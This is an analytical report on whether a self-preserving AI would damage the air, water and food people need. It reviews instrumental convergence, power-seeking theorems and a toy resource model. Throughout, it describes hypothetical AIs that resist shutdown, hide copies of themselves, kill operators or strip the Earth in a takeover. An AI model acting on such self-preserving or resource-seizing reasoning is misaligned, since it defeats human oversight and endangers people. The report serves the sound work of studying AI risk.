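# Would a Self-Preserving AI Damage the Conditions People Need to Live?

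## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that a capable AI with almost any goal would have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. Many of them conclude that such a system would endanger humanity. That conclusion requires several further steps. This report examines one of them, whether an AI that protects itself would also have to ruin the air, water, food and temperatures that people depend on.

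An AI that runs in a data centre might have the single goal of calculating as many decimals of pi as it can. It can't calculate any more if its operators switch it off, so staying on serves its goal, and so does getting whatever keeps it on. It needs electricity for its chips, cooling to remove their heat, and spare parts to replace disks, fans and processors as they wear out. It also needs protection against fire, flood, theft and operators who might switch it off.

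People need breathable air, clean fresh water, food, and a temperature that the body can stand. These are the living conditions at issue.

The two lists partly overlap. Data centres need electricity and people need food, and these needs can compete for land, because a field can hold solar panels or wheat but not much of both. Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating fresh water that people nearby might want to drink. Chips and bodies both fail when they get too hot. In each case, though, the machine has more options. Its power can come from a reactor, its cooling can use seawater or a sealed loop of another fluid, and cold that would kill a person makes the cooling easier. Food and oxygen are only on the human list, and oxygen corrodes the metal in machines.

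An AI needs spare parts to keep running, and at present people mine the metals, make the chips and drive the trucks. An AI that let them suffocate would soon run out of replacements. Until machines can do this work, the list of what the AI needs indirectly includes the list of what people need to live.

An AI that wanted only to keep one data centre running would not threaten the air people breathe, since people already live alongside a great many data centres. The worry starts when the AI has reason to want much more than one and gives no weight to how its growth affects everyone else.

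### Goals, drives and convergence

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues to achieve something else. For the pi calculator, computing decimals is the final goal and getting electricity is an instrumental one. "Value" and "want" need not imply feeling here. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), for example, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro calls any system intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to do so, however its engineers built it.

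Self-preservation means keeping oneself running and keeping one's goals unchanged. If an AI's goal is to calculate decimals of pi, being reprogrammed to calculate the square root of two is as bad by that goal as being shut down, because either way it will produce no more decimals of pi. Most people value their own survival for its own sake, but an AI need not. In the arguments that follow, unless the text says otherwise, the AI's self-preservation is instrumental, meaning that it preserves itself because doing so helps it achieve its other goals.

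Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave the first systematic list of such instrumental goals. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, to state their goals clearly and act on them consistently, to guard those goals against modification, to protect themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, a qualification that people who cite him tend to drop. His recurring example is a chess robot, which has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it because an unplugged robot wins no games. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that if the robot expects its roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has reason to kill the roboticist, since nothing in a goal about chess counts against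 murder. More computing power and money would also be useful to the robot, so it has reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that "very smart people" still disputed this logic.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. His claim is more careful than Omohundro's because it is about what many agents are likely to do, and he names circumstances that weaken it. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way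 to do it or that faces rivals of similar strength. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular machine, as long as something with the same goal continues. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have an instrumental goal, such as filing a tax return, without feeling any urge to pursue it.

Both men argued informally. Later researchers have tried to prove when a goal gives an agent reason to seek power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Their proofs depend heavily on what they assume about the goal.

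### Indifference

An agent is indifferent to people if it has no preference about what happens to them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) formalizes indifference by dividing the universe into regions and giving the agent a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent values it. That number is the sum of one term for each region. The agent is indifferent to region *i* if that region's term is constant, so that U<sub>i</sub>(s) = U<sub>i</sub>(s′) for any two states s and s′ the region could be in. If people live in region *i*, the term is the same whether the region is temperate and full of people or frozen with nobody in it.

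This differs from hostility and from having no reason to touch region *i*. The agent can still use the region for what it yields elsewhere. It can also have instrumental reasons to look after the region, for instance because the people there make spare parts.

The argument assumes that an AI would be indifferent to human welfare. Bostrom observes that even an intelligent alien, as a product of evolution, would probably have motives to do with food, air, temperature and injury, whereas an artificial mind need have none of them. He also argues, in what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a machine clever enough to be dangerous would not necessarily be kind. The thesis does not establish what goals real AI systems will have, and Bostrom allows that deliberate effort might produce one that values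 human welfare. A reader who rejects the assumption of indifference therefore need not accept the argument's conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect disaster, more or less predict indifference. They write in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the issue is "not malice, but indifference".

### Three things "need to harm" can mean

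Someone who asks whether a self-preserving AI would have to damage the conditions people need to live may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

The strictest claim is that harm is unavoidable, meaning that no course of action would let the AI pursue its goal and leave living conditions intact. This is plainly false for the pi calculator in its one data centre. It is true of a few peculiar goals, such as turning every atom of the Earth's surface into paperclips, which would destroy all farmland. But none of the authors above defends it for AI systems in general.

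An AI may "need" to harm people in a weaker sense, that harm is the option that achieves most of its goal. A chess player "needs" to give up a bishop in this sense when other moves are legal but worse. Bostrom's pi calculator might cooperate with people for years because cooperation yields the most decimals. Once it expects more decimals from destroying the human species, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Whether harm becomes the best option depends on the alternatives. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, agents trade and cooperate for as long as this gains them more than seizing the resources would. The physicist Frank Tipler, one of the critics they answer, thinks resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

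The remaining claim is that an AI will harm people unless it makes an effort to avoid it. A builder who drains a marsh kills the frogs in it, though he gains nothing from their death. To save them, he would have to survey the site, change the plan and lose a few weeks. Their death is a side effect, a result that he causes but does not aim at. On this reading, whether the AI harms people depends on how much it would have to give up to keep the damage away from them, and how much it has reason to give up.

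An example shows how the last two claims relate. Suppose that careless growth would let the AI produce a billion units of its goal, and that growth careful enough to preserve living conditions would produce one unit fewer. An AI that values nothing else, and always takes the option with the highest expected value, will choose careless growth. For such an AI, harm is the best option whenever avoiding it would reduce output at all, so the two claims are equivalent. If the AI also values people's living conditions at two units, whether because it cares about them slightly or because it finds people useful, it will choose careful growth. A motive worth two billionths of the AI's potential output is therefore enough to reverse its choice, even though the physical facts are the same.

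Most of the dispute is about this third sense of "need". In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers what would happen after a takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power against the wishes of the people who built them. If those systems had no motive of any kind to keep people alive, he expects everyone would die, probably through industrial expansion (the rapid growth of machine-run mines, factories, power plants and computers). Soares reaches the same conclusion about a truly indifferent AI in *But why would the AI kill us?* They disagree about how likely an AI is to have such a motive. Greenblatt thinks that sparing people would take a tiny fraction of the resources such systems could eventually reach, and that the systems would more likely than not have some small motive to do it. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way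 that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the entire problem of giving it the goals its makers intend.

An AI would not necessarily spare people just because doing so took few resources. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that an AI could gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing people, but still put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. Whether people survive is also only part of the question, since an AI could keep them alive without preserving the Earth's air and water. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a very slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house people in a shelter. He thinks preserving the Earth would take more resources than that, though still few.

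### Four routes to harm

An AI could come to damage people or their living conditions in four ways.

- **By-product of industry.** The AI builds power plants, mines and factories on such a scale that their heat, pollution and use of land and water leave too little of what people need.
- **Removal of a threat.** People could switch the AI off or build a rival to it, so it disables or kills them, or wrecks what they depend on.
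- **Competition between AIs.** Several AIs race for resources or fight one another, and one that slowed down to protect people would lose ground to those that did not.
- **A direct wish.** The AI has a final goal about people themselves, which it can achieve only by changing or harming them.

How much heat or pollution the first route involves is an engineering question that doesn't depend on any theory of goals. The second and third routes depend on the balance of power between people and AI or among the AIs, so they can lead to harm even where an AI would willingly have accepted a small loss to avoid it. Greenblatt, in notes he calls low-effort, guesses that a takeover would carry about a 15% chance of human extinction through industrial expansion, against about 4% through a direct wish for it. These numbers are one person's judgement and rest on no data, but people who worry about this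 commonly rank the two causes in the same order.

A direct wish about people does not follow from self-preservation. The convergence argument applies to agents whatever their final goals, so it gives no reason to expect a particular final goal about people. Omohundro's chess robot has reason to stop the roboticist from unplugging it, but if he had no way to shut it down, self-preservation would give it no reason to do anything to him. If it altered his brain to make him docile, it would be doing so to remove a threat. Greenblatt suggests that a direct wish could instead come from training, because people figure so prominently in what AI systems learn from that a system might end up with odd preferences about them. Whether that happens depends on how developers train AI, and an experiment in which a system resists shutdown gives no evidence about it either way.

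## When a goal gives an AI reason to protect itself and gain power

Suppose an AI can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about any one of three others, such as calculating a record number of digits of pi, winning a chess title or filling a warehouse with paperclips. Nobody knows its goal, so assume that the value it places on each outcome is an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to have the highest value, so staying on is best for three goals in four.

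Staying on is best for most goals because it keeps more outcomes within reach. If it kept 99 outcomes within reach instead of three, it would be best for 99 goals in 100. The calculation assumes that nothing about the AI's design makes any of the four outcomes more likely than the others to rank first. Much of the dispute is about whether that assumption is reasonable.

### How the theorem works

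Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result. They model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. There is a finite list of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines how likely each next state is. The agent's goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, so a reward *t* steps away counts γ<sup>*t*</sup> times as much as an immediate one. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward possible.

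The paper's running example is a tiny maze. From the start, the agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. The left room has one spot where it can stay for good, and the right room has two. Counting shutdown, the agent could settle in four places, and it can reach three of them only by staying on.

The proof works by shuffling rewards. Suppose a goal assigns 10 to shutdown and 3, 2 and 1 to the other three places. An agent with this goal does best to shut down. If we swap the values of shutdown and the first of the other places, the agent does best to stay on. Each shuffle that favours shutdown can be paired in this way with its own shuffle that favours staying on, so at least as many shuffles favour staying on as favour shutting down. "Most goals" in the theorem means that this holds for every reward function.

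That guarantees only half. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the figure for this maze to at least three quarters, because the value of shutdown can be swapped with any of three others. Of the 24 ways to distribute the four numbers in the example, six give the 10 to shutdown and 18 give it to somewhere else.

The theorem applies when the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another. The right room contains a copy of the left room plus something extra, so for most goals going right is at least as good as going left, whatever the discount rate. Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, but the condition is much easier to meet for an agent that maximises only its average reward over an unlimited future, because then only the places where it can end up matter. Shutdown is one such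 place, and if there are several others, ending up in one of them is better for most goals. The agent can't reach them after shutdown, so it has to avoid being shut down.

Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost cuts the player off from thousands of end states they could still reach by staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that dying at once would be best under perhaps one reward function in a million. Very few of those million functions would resemble the game's real scoring.

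### What "power" measures

The same model puts a number on power. Roughly, the power of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average over goals of [V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V*(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent starting in state *s* could collect, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that one state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose which of two states to move to and stay in permanently has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

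Optimal agents do not always seek power, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. One path leads to three destinations and gives the agent more power, while another leads more directly to two of them. The direct path is better for two thirds of goals, because the path with more power is a detour.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

The theorem applies to optimal policies in a finite world that the agent observes completely. Trained systems are rarely optimal and rarely observe everything that matters. Turner later extended the theory to learned policies in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

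The shutdown result also depends on the agent being far-sighted. If γ is 0, an agent at the start of the maze compares only the next three states, so a third rather than a quarter of randomly drawn goals favour shutdown. The difference would be much larger in Pac-Man, because the thousands of end states lie many moves ahead and only a few squares are next to the player.

The most important assumption here is that every shuffle of a goal counts equally. Suppose a company trains a system to give customers correct answers. A shuffle that swaps the reward for a correct answer with the reward for an insult counts as much as the original, although nobody would build the insulting version on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. They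 also caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

The theorem also does not describe what happens to anyone else. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### How far an agent would go for power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them. The second is that many intelligent agents would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe depends on a third, stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue things like power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.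 Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

He mainly criticises an argument by Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, that relies on a distinction between misaligned behaviour and misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and arises from problems with the AI's objectives. Misaligned power-seeking is narrower, because the AI must also try to gain or keep power in ways that nobody intended. For example, a pi calculator that prints digits without checking them because its makers rewarded it for speed is misaligned. It seeks power only if it also does something like taking over other people's computers to print faster. Carlsmith expects that misaligned AIs will generally have an incentive to seek power, since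 power helps with almost any objective.

Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not worrying. To justify the worry, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything. He grants that training can produce wrong goals. One simple agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests once keys were plentiful. But he thinks such mistakes become rarer and smaller as systems learn from more of the world. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds.

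The refusal is weak evidence. It shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but a system could do that and still have a goal that favours the plan. Tests in which systems can act on their choices give more direct evidence.

Thorstad's objections to the theorem itself are stronger. He argues that it is used at the wrong step in the argument. If an AI already had a catastrophic aim, its resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop it, but that resistance is no reason to expect the AI to have such an aim.

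Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it counts sheep. If 97 such states replace shutdown in the four-outcome example, Dreamland is best for 97 goals in 100. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, engineers could therefore make AI safe by building a Dreamland. But Thorstad finds it plausible that a clever agent would see counting sheep forever as much the same as being off. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

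Finally, he doubts that shuffled goals have much to do with real agents' goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her makes more of the shuffles favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

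The best reply is that training matters but may not fully determine an AI's goal. Thorstad's upbringing presumably addressed robbing people directly, whereas developers might reward an AI for computing decimals and never test how it responds to shutdown. Many different goals would then have earned it the same rewards. If those goals differ in what they favour once the AI has more freedom, most of them may still favour keeping that freedom. So the counting argument has some force wherever training leaves the goal open, and less as training covers more of the situations that matter.

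Dreamland similarly answers that only differences relevant to the goal should count. If the goal is about paperclips, the difference between an empty warehouse and a full one is relevant, but the difference between one sheep and ten is not. The original example still works under this rule, but whoever does the counting must already know something about the goal.

### How strong the bias is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's goals are random, and finds that this supports much less than Bostrom claimed. He imagines an AI that assigns a value to every way the world could turn out. Every outcome is equally likely to get a high value, the values are spread symmetrically around their average, and knowing one value gives no information about the others. The AI then picks the option with the highest expected value.

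In a single decision between two options, each option is best for half of all such goals, whatever the options are. This holds even if one of them is "survive" and the other "be destroyed". With *n* options, each has at least a 1 in 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> chance of being best, which is a quarter for three options and an eighth for four. (This last result requires that the AI may care about how an outcome comes about as well as about the outcome. An AI that wants to compute pi might rather not take time off to turn people into computers.)

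This is consistent with the three-in-four example, where staying on is favoured only because the AI can then choose among three outcomes. If chance picked the outcome instead, staying on would be best for only half of Gallow's random goals.

Gallow finds the same effect in a game where the AI sees one prize a day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With four prizes, taking the first is best for a quarter of goals and waiting is best for the rest. So he accepts that random goals produce a bias towards options that allow more choices later. He also finds biases towards options that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose the AI would choose *a* if its desires changed, but could choose either *a* or *b* if it kept them. There are then three possible results, since getting *a* with changed desires differs from getting *a* with the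 present ones, and two of the three involve keeping its desires. If the values of these results are independent and drawn from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best for two-thirds of goals.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, they argue, so it is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. They may be right, but an AI that decides beforehand whether to allow a change to its goal, and judges by the goal it still has, would usually count the change as a loss. Gallow's calculation describes this case.

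Gallow thinks none of these biases comes close to showing that catastrophe is the default outcome. A bias towards having more choices isn't necessarily a bias towards survival. Suppose an AI can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of destruction and the same choice again if it survives. Playing allows more later choices, so an AI with random goals is biased towards playing. A bias can also make an outcome more likely while leaving it very unlikely. People who pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they almost certainly won't pick either. And an AI may have no reason to pursue something that would be useful to have. If its only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the delivery.

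His result about pairs of options weakens the argument less than it seems to. In the prize game with 100 prizes, any two complete plans, such as "take the 5th" and "take the 60th", are equally likely to be the better one. Yet 99 of the 100 plans begin with waiting, so for 99 goals in 100 the AI should wait on the first day. Similarly, two particular plans for an AI's future could be equally likely to be the better one even if most of the best plans begin with staying on. How many of them do depends on the AI's situation, and assuming that its goals are random isn't enough to tell us.

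Discussing a draft of the paper, Gallow said that critics should object to how he spread probabilities over desires, and asked what they would use instead. One plausible alternative is to consider only goals that people might actually give an AI, by design or by accident. Many of these goals are about a few things, such as profit, decimals or paperclips, and not about how the AI gets them. For such goals, the main drawback of gathering power is delay, so the bias could be much stronger than Gallow finds if the goal extends far into the future. But this depends on which goals AI systems will have, and Gallow ends his paper by asking for evidence about that.

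### When one option gives more power than another

In the examples so far, one option clearly leaves more possibilities open. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) asks when we can say that one position gives an agent more power than another.

Tarsney describes each position by the lotteries the agent could choose from there, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. He assumes only that every way of shuffling the random goal's values among the outcomes is equally likely, that no goal is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.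 If the larger set of lotteries also extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position and would accept some risk to reach it.

Survival comes close to fitting this definition. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so it has only one lottery left. An agent that survives could usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other lotteries to choose from. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that survival is useful for most goals, though he admits that the argument is slightly idealised. If the agent has to fight off its operators to survive, for instance, it can't get the outcome in which nobody fought.

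The ranking fails in other cases. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1 in 4, while the other nine have 1 in 12 each. An agent that is happy with nine outcomes and dreads the tenth does best in the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, compared with 11 chances in 12 in the second. An agent that wants only one of the ten does best in the second, where its chance is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on which kind of goal is more common. Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover every such pair of positions and still predict what random agents will do.

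The prediction is more reliable when an agent could get nearly absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. The gaps in the ranking therefore matter less if a future AI has a real chance of getting that much power. Tarsney thinks the theory may predict little in a world like the present one, where nobody has such a chance and seeking power is risky.

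The difficulty is that an AI that seeks absolute power may fail to get it. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of complete success and gets nothing if it fails. It should leave people in charge if it expects that to bring 90% of the best possible result, but it should try for power if it expects only 10%. Tarsney acknowledges exceptions for agents whose prospects are already good and for agents that would lose a lot by seeking power, and these may well be the cases that matter.

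An AI might also be averse to seeking power, regardless of what it would gain. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about the AI, this aversion is no more likely than a liking for power, so the two cancel out. But developers who try to train either disposition into their systems will choose the aversion, and experiments are needed to find out how often they succeed. Tarsney is right, though, that the worry doesn't require a confident prediction. He writes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to justify concern.

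Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the more basic problem that any argument of this kind needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He doubts that the existing accounts support the conclusion that such an AI would be dangerous. Tarsney's proofs use one that assumes the agent maximises expected value. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the usual argument that all highly capable agents must come to satisfy it.

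### From surviving to harming

If an AI built to calculate pi had strong reason to survive and keep its options open, it might copy itself onto rented computers in several countries. The copies would make it harder to switch off and let it do more, but people's air and water would stay much the same.

These theorems define power for each agent separately, so one agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. But if they want different toppings and won't give way, one of them can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking agents tend to take power from others.

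An AI whose operators want to switch it off, like Omohundro's chess robot, is in conflict with them over whether it stays on. It might weaken their control by persuading them, hiding a copy of itself, making itself too useful to lose, or killing them. Which option best serves its goal depends on its abilities and on what the people around it can do. Gallow points out that people who threaten to change an AI's desires may still be useful to it in other ways, and that a future without people might offer it fewer choices.

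An AI could also resist being switched off without competing with people for land, water or air. It would compete for these only if it had a use for them and gained more by taking them than by leaving them alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares include resources in their model for this reason, and their result depends on what the AI would have to give up to take and use those resources.

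## Why indifference does not protect the place where people live

In a mathematical model built by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an AI's indifference to the place where people live does not protect that place. If the agent in the model can get something useful there without a lasting loss to itself, it will take it.

The paper is modest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, describes it as a workshop poster in its announcement, *New paper* (2015). By the paper's own account, its theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. But the model shows which assumptions the conclusion requires, and therefore what a critic can deny.

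Turner, Gallow and Tarsney all ask how many possible goals would favour power. Thorstad notes that most theorems about power-seeking build on Turner's model, but that this theorem is an exception. It applies to any single goal that meets its conditions and doesn't count goals, so doubts about random goals don't affect it. Whether it applies to a real AI depends on whether that AI would meet those conditions.

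### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

In the model, each region *i* of the universe has a state s<sub>i</sub>, and at each step the agent chooses an action a<sub>i</sub> to take there. The region's next state, T<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>i</sub>), depends only on its current state and the agent's action there.

The agent also has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. Resources include energy, matter, machines and techniques. The resources it commits to a region determine what it can do there. For example, it may be unable to act in a distant region until it has the means to travel there. Regions affect one another only through this stock. The agent can mine iron in one region and build with it in another, but nothing moves between regions by itself. The agent's utility depends only on the final state of the universe, and the agent always follows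 a strategy that maximizes this utility.

A null action is one that yields no new resources. Doing nothing is a null action, and so is painting a mountain blue, which changes the region but adds no resources. Cutting down a forest for fuel is a non-null action.

A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields extra. If it needs no resources to begin with, it is a "free lunch". The paper's example of a cheap lunch is making solar panels, which uses energy at first and later produces more. The formal definition is stricter, because every step has to return what it used. The panels qualify only if one step is long enough to cover both making them and recovering the energy. The model allows this because it doesn't penalize delay.

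### The three theorems

Under Theorem 1, an agent that is indifferent to region *i* has at least one optimal strategy that takes resources from it, provided that some optimal strategy leaves enough resources unused to start a cheap lunch there. If that strategy takes nothing from region *i*, the agent can add the cheap lunch to it. The lunch returns whatever it uses, so the agent can still do everything it planned elsewhere. Because the agent is indifferent to changes in region *i*, taking the resources is no worse than leaving them, though it may be no better.

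Theorem 2 shows why the agent would take resources from a region it is indifferent to. Let *u* be the highest utility it can get from all the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Suppose a cheap lunch in region *i* would supply what it needs for a better plan *b* elsewhere, so that U(*b*) > *u*. Then every optimal strategy takes something from region *i*. A strategy that takes nothing gets at most *u* from the other regions, and since the agent is indifferent to region *i*, nothing that happens there can raise its utility.

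Theorem 3 covers agents that do care about the region. Let Δu<sub>i</sub> be the difference between the values the agent places on the best and the worst state that region *i* could be in. If

U(*b*) > *u* + Δu<sub>i</sub>

then every optimal strategy still takes something from region *i*. Even if taking the resources turned the best possible state of the region into the worst, the agent would gain more elsewhere than it lost.

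The theorem therefore implies that the agent leaves the region alone only if Δu<sub>i</sub> is at least as large as U(*b*) − *u*, the gain from stripping it. For an indifferent agent Δu<sub>i</sub> is zero, so it strips the region for any gain.

Reaching the threshold does not guarantee the region's safety, because Δu<sub>i</sub> measures how much the agent cares about the region, not which outcomes it prefers there. An AI that wanted to cover the Earth with statues of its maker would care a great deal about the region where people live, and would ruin it.

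### A universe of eight bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with an example called the Bit Universe. Every region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's count multiplied by a weight for that region.

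Suppose people live in a region of four 1s, and the only other region has four 0s and a weight of 1. If the agent spares the people's region, it must get its energy from the other one, so it burns two of the 0s and flips the remaining two, for 2 units of utility. If it strips the people's region, it gets four units of energy and flips all four 0s, for 4 units of utility. Stripping the region gains it 2 units, so it will spare the people only if its total concern for their region reaches 2, or 0.5 for each of their four bits.

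The agent could also take only some of the people's bits. The totals below are for a level of concern just below the threshold and one just above it.

| People's bits burned | 1s in the other region | Total utility if each of the people's bits is worth 0.4 | Total utility if each is worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.6 | **4.4** |
| 1 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
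| 4 | 4 | **4.0** | 4.0 |

With a concern level of 0.4, the agent does best by burning everything the people have, and with 0.6 it does best by burning nothing. Such a small difference in concern has this effect because every bit is worth the same to the agent. If each further loss mattered more to it than the one before, it might stop partway.

The threshold also depends on what else the agent could use. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a slightly different Bit Universe, in which a 0 is a spent bit that yields no energy. If we change only that rule in the example, an agent that spared the people would have no energy. Stripping their region would then gain it 4 units instead of 2, so its concern for them would have to be twice as great for it to spare them.

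Now suppose the people's region has two 1s and two 0s, and that people need both, as they might need both fields and forests. An agent that values only the 1s there will flip the 0s or burn them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that for any weight above zero, at most one 0 will be left. They conclude that whatever the agent values, it won't leave the people's region alone. This is too strong even for their own model, because in the first example, where the region has only 1s, an agent with a high enough weight does leave it alone.

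Thorstad objects that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the AI's designers, who could give the people's region a large one. Easily obtained resources would then flow into that region, which doesn't seem catastrophic. He is right that the theorems don't show that a low weight is likely. For that, Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on a separate claim, that human preferences are complicated and unlikely to match an AI's.

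That claim is weaker for living conditions than for everything people value, because engineers can measure oxygen, temperature and clean water much more easily than justice or friendship. But even with a correct description of breathable air, the AI would still have to care about it. Thorstad's point that designers could choose the weight holds only if they can make a trained system care about what they choose.

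### Why "there is more energy in space" is not an answer

Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, argued that AIs, unlike humans, are suited to life away from the Earth and will be the ones to colonise space. They might still have reason to compete with us for the Earth, even though space has far more energy and matter and computers might be easier to run there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an AI could use resources both in space and on Earth. Anyone claiming it would leave the Earth alone would have to show that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this hard to believe, because so much energy reaches the land as sunlight or is stored in living things, and people already extract a surplus from it easily. Soares likewise argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the biosphere is worth using if it holds more energy than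 it takes to extract, however much the Sun has.

The Bit Universe shows why if we add two regions of space, with four bits each, to which the agent is indifferent, and give the agent twenty 0s to flip instead of four. If the agent spares the people, it burns the eight bits in space and six of the 0s, and flips the other fourteen. If it also strips the people's region, it needs to burn only four of the 0s and can flip sixteen. Stripping the people's region still lets the agent flip two more 0s, even though space has twice as much energy as that region.

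If the agent had only the original four 0s to flip, space would supply all the energy it needed, and Theorem 2 would no longer apply because the people's bits would add nothing. By Theorem 1, burning those bits would still be one of its optimal strategies, but so would leaving them alone. "It will go to space instead" is therefore a good reply only if the agent would have no use for more resources than space provides.

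Abundance does reduce the share of its best possible result that the agent gives up by sparing people. That share is half in the small universe (2 out of 4) and an eighth in the larger one (2 out of 16). With the resources of a whole solar system, it could be far smaller, as Greenblatt expects.

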